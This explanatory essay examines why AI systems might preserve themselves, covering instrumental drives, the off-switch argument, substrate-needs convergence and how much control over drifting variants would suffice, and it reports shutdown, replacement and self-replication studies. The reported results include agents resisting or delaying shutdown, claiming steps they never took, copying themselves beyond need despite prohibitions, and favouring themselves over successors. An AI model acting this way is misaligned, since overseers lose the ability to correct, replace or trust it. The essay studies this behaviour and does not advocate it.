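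Tools can still do enormous harm. Taylor compares them to a very big gun, and a self-sustaining AI to a big gun "possessed by an alien soul". A commenter objected that AI tools could also corrupt people's values, for example by producing persuasive arguments for any conclusion, and that resisting this would require some philosophy. Taylor replied that people could mostly avoid such tools, which seems optimistic if the tools are in everyday use. Taylor's argument depends on people remaining able to correct the systems they use, and a tool could also undermine that ability.

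### Why a system might protect itself

An agent may protect itself because its assigned goal requires it to keep running. In 2008, Omohundro described self-protection as a basic drive of goal-directed systems, and in 2012 Bostrom argued that it would help an advanced agent achieve almost any final goal. If the coding agent's program passes 6 of its 10 tests and the server is about to shut down, keeping the server running would let the agent work on the other 4.

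*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents handle decisions about themselves, cites a 2017 result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an agent certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch unless the person holding the switch is perfectly rational. Suppose the agent is certain that its plan is worth 5 to the user, who presses the switch by mistake 10% of the time. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and disabling it is worth 5.

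Now suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5, and the user misjudges which 10% of the time. With a working switch, the plan's expected value is (0.5 × 0.9 × 5) − (0.5 × 0.1 × 5) = 2. With the switch disabled, it is 0, so the uncertain agent does not disable the switch.

A system may also protect itself because the systems that didn't are gone, or because, as the autopoietic tradition says of organisms, continuing is its own intrinsic goal. All three can produce the same behavior. One way to tell them apart is to offer a replacement that would finish the job equally well:

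| Source of self-preservation | Response to an equally good replacement |
|---|---|
| A means to an assigned goal | Accepts it, since the goal will still be met |
| Selection among systems that last | Depends on which tendencies survived |
| An intrinsic goal | Resists, unless something else matters more to it |

People can give an AI system the goal of preserving itself, so resisting a replacement wouldn't prove that the goal is intrinsic in the autopoietic sense. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. When the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, an automated judge rated its self-preservation 8 out of 10. The model argued for its own continuation but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

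### Aristotle's house and bed

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle to explain how an AI system's self-preservation differs from an organism's. An oak has the source of its growth within itself, whereas a bed has a purpose only because people make and use it. A wooden bed can burn because it is made of wood, but someone would have to rebuild it for it to become a bed again.

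Fourie thinks AI systems are like beds in this respect, and explains their instrumental goals by Aristotle's hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, but a brick doesn't aim to be part of a house. Similarly, if designers give an AI a long task where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire more even though nobody asked it to. That need comes from the assigned task and ends with it. Once its tests pass, the coding agent has no further reason to keep the server running, whereas an oak's growth doesn't serve a task that can be finished.

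Other cases may be accidents. Aristotle gives the example of a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Fourie suggests that training, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure can combine in ways nobody planned and produce behavior that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal.

Fourie concludes that developers should manage these tendencies, for instance by making systems plan less far ahead, rather than expect to remove them like bugs. But the coding agent's goal only requires that some agent finish the program. If another agent can resume from a saved log, the first one hardly needs to survive. Designers can therefore remove some of these tendencies by changing what the task requires.

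Taylor's robot economy is harder to classify because, unlike a bed, it could rebuild itself. Fourie counts AI systems as artifacts even when they modify themselves, because people imposed ends on them. But people might build the first robots to make paper, and after many generations the surviving factories might have nothing in common except that they rebuild themselves. The goal of making paper would then explain how the factories began but not why they still exist.

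### Selection among systems that last

*Does robust agency require a self?* argues that future AI might care mainly about preserving itself. An agent in a changing or hostile world has to decide when thinking is worth the resources it uses, and the essay holds that this takes a self that bears the loss. Agents without one "don't get to play for very long". The essay considers self-preservation less immediately catastrophic than making endless paperclips, because it is a goal an AI can satisfy.

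The essay presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The argument doesn't refute Bostrom's version, which concerns what is possible, but selection could affect which goals become common. People currently do much of this selection. A company can withdraw a model that its customers can't turn off, so allowing shutdown may help a line of models survive. The selection pressure would change if AI systems could last without anyone's approval.

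Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have developed this idea into a theory they call substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material a system is made of. They argue that a self-sustaining AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals it started with. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction, limits the theory to AI comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient ecosystem of machines. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to five claims:

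1. The AI has to keep replacing its parts, and the parts and their code will vary in ways it can't fully predict.
2. Some variants will be better than others at maintaining or multiplying themselves, so they will become more common.
3. No system can have enough control to protect its original goals from this process indefinitely.
4. The conditions that suit machines are incompatible with those that suit living things.
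5. Machines will have a competitive advantage over living things.

An AI that depended on nobody would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that supply its hardware. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* argues that even a single AI would be a population of parts that store different code and wear out at different times. This is plausible, because manufacturing is never exact and a learning system keeps adding new code by design.

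The second claim follows if variants differ in how well they last and nothing removes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that evolution is slow. A gene that gives its bearers 3% more children takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Supporters of the theory answer that this calculation assumes random mutations passed from parent to child, whereas software can change through learning and copy itself in moments. Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years.

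The claim about incompatible conditions is weaker. Making chips requires chemicals that would kill people and temperatures of around 1,400°C to melt the silicon, but factories already keep such conditions indoors. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* replies that people limit the damage because they need a livable environment, which machines wouldn't need. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarizes Landry's argument that a barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, since machines that got through one gap could multiply and consume everything. The barrier has to be perfect only if nobody can stop the machines that get through, so this argument depends mostly on the claim about control.

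### How much control is enough

Control would have to keep variants that drop their assigned goal from outgrowing the systems that still pursue it. Suppose there are 1,000 self-repairing factories that pursue their assigned goal and grow in number by 5% a year, and one variant that has dropped the goal and whose numbers grow by 10% a year. The ratio of variants to ordinary factories rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, so they become equally common after about 148 years.

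Suppose inspectors dismantle 5% of the variants every year. The variants then grow by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, which is less than 1.05, so they never catch up. Imperfect control is enough here as long as it outweighs the variants' advantage.

Supporters of the theory answer that checking for unwanted variants favors the ones that escape detection. If inspectors miss 1 variant in 100, the hidden ones start at one per 100,000 ordinary factories and catch up after about 247 years, only about a century later than variants would without inspection.

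Critics reply that an AI could keep variants from arising at all. Information theory shows that error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as anyone likes, and without variation there is no selection. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the AI takes a majority vote:

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
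|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 15 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

One critic proposes a large population of identical AIs that keep checking one another's software and switch off any copy that has changed.

The theory's supporters accept that this works for bits. But they say that a system needs a definition of an error before it can correct one, and that errors are harder to define at higher levels. A checksum can confirm that a file arrived intact, but not that the file is harmless. A learning system is also supposed to change, so a difference from yesterday's version isn't necessarily a fault. A critic commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* points out that engineers often keep failure rates very low with backups and safety margins, and argues that a more intelligent system should be better at this. A supporter replies that control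 fails where nobody thought to look. A door came off a Boeing plane in flight even though the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it.

The majority vote shows a practical advantage of stating goals separately. A goal written as text, such as "make the program pass its tests", can be copied any number of times without changing. It is harder to protect how a system acts on that text. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, refused fewer harmful requests after saving notes on its work. A vote among identical copies with the same notes wouldn't have detected the problem.

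Supporters of the theory need a much stronger claim, that no possible system could control its own variants well enough. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out the proof and argues only that the theory is plausible. Some critics also argue that an AI that shared human values would foresee the danger and shut itself down. Supporters answer that this assumes the AI would keep those values long enough to act on them.

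The risk of irreversible drift also depends on how long the system lasts. If the chance is one in a million each year, the total is about 0.1% after 1,000 years but over 99.99% after 10 million. If the chance is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the system lasts. Critics who expect AI to get better at checking itself assume something like the second case. Supporters expect the opposite, because a more capable system has more parts that can interact. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining AI would keep its goals forever, but it doesn't show that the AI must lose them within any particular time.

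### Shutdown and replacement in tests

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person lets an agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access. They count it as self-preservation if the agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason.

Agents did this in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, what the person needed didn't happen. In 43%, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

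Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates of noncompliance in *ShutdownMod*, which used a different design. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of ordinary computer work and let the agent check whether the request came from an authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

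Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies, had the highest rate in *SurvAIval* but failed to comply at most 1.1% of the time in each of the three settings in *ShutdownMod*. If it had a strong general drive to survive, we would expect it to fail to comply more often in *ShutdownMod*. However, the situations differed a great deal. *ShutdownMod* gives a direct order, while *SurvAIval* leaves the decision to the agent, often with permanent deletion at stake and nobody reviewing what it does.

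Agents in *ShutdownMod* mostly gave reasons related to the task or the request. On the command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of the noncompliant responses and put the task first in 22%. In one case, the model Kimi K3 was warned that the budget was nearly gone and told to stop, but it treated the warning as a reason to hurry and finish a fix. None of Biyani and colleagues' categories concerns the agent's own survival, though some responses fall under "other" or give no reason.

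Some of this resistance may be useful. When Claude Fable 5 had no way to check requests, its noncompliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. But when the researchers planted fake shutdown orders in files, Fable 5 obeyed only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

Other results fit less well with the view that self-preservation is a means to an end. In *SurvAIval*, self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent was threatened with deletion, and in 12% when it was threatened with a restriction instead. The researchers varied eight pressures, and only lowering this one made agents cite their own fate less often. Lowering four others made them cite the task less often. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, and a model may only be playing a character who wants to survive, but it can still block a shutdown if it has access to tools.

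*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the replacement test. Researchers showed a model the same benchmark results in two roles, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor, and asked whether to switch. They also asked it as a neutral judge, which helps separate bias from reasonable doubts about switching. In similar research, Zhang and colleagues report that models favor themselves most when the successor is only slightly better.

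People who think only living things have goals of their own might expect less of this behavior. *Questioning Computationalism* describes a prediction by the researcher Sahil that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very willfully. In the comments, one reader asks what evidence would show otherwise. The shutdown tests can't settle this because they measure what agents do, and a supporter of the prediction can deny that any of it is willful.

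### Copying without self-maintenance

An agent that copies itself might seem closer to maintaining itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models, now fairly old, ten times in each of two settings. In one, the agent had to deal with a surge in demand, and starting a few more copies of its service was a reasonable solution. In the other, it had to keep its service available while an automatic process shut copies down. The table gives the share of trials in which some of the models made more copies than they needed:

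| Model | Surge in demand | Copies being shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (standard mode) | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

A model's behavior in one setting poorly predicted its behavior in the other. The instructions in the second setting made continuous service the agent's "primary mission", so copying the service was a means to an assigned goal, even when the agent copied it excessively.

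The researchers also tried threatening agents directly. When they forbade o4-mini to use the cluster's resources, it still copied itself in 2 of 10 trials. When they added that failure would mean shutdown, it copied itself in 3, and the number of trials with too many copies rose from zero to two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies in either case. The researchers conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can make it disregard constraints, but they have very little evidence for this.

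Earlier studies mostly tested whether agents could copy themselves when told to. In one by Pan and colleagues, 11 of 32 systems could do so from start to finish.

People supplied nearly everything these copies ran on. In the *Agent Matrix* experiments, the researchers provided the servers, along with four graphics processors for each experiment with an open model. The proprietary models ran in outside data centers, so a "copy" of one included the service that called the model but not the model's weights.

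RepliBench, another test, divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, running them on other computers and continuing to run there. An agent that could do all four would still depend on people to make processors, generate power and repair data centers. It would be in the same position as Taylor's moon base and would fail the test for closure to efficient causation.

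An agent could become partly independent much sooner by earning the money for its own server. Suppose the coding agent needs $50 a month and has to find paying customers. The wording of the user's instruction could stay the same, but the agent would now have to earn money to carry it out, and paid work would take time away from the user's program. If many such agents competed for customers and the ones that ran out of money shut down, the survivors would tend to be those that put paid work first.
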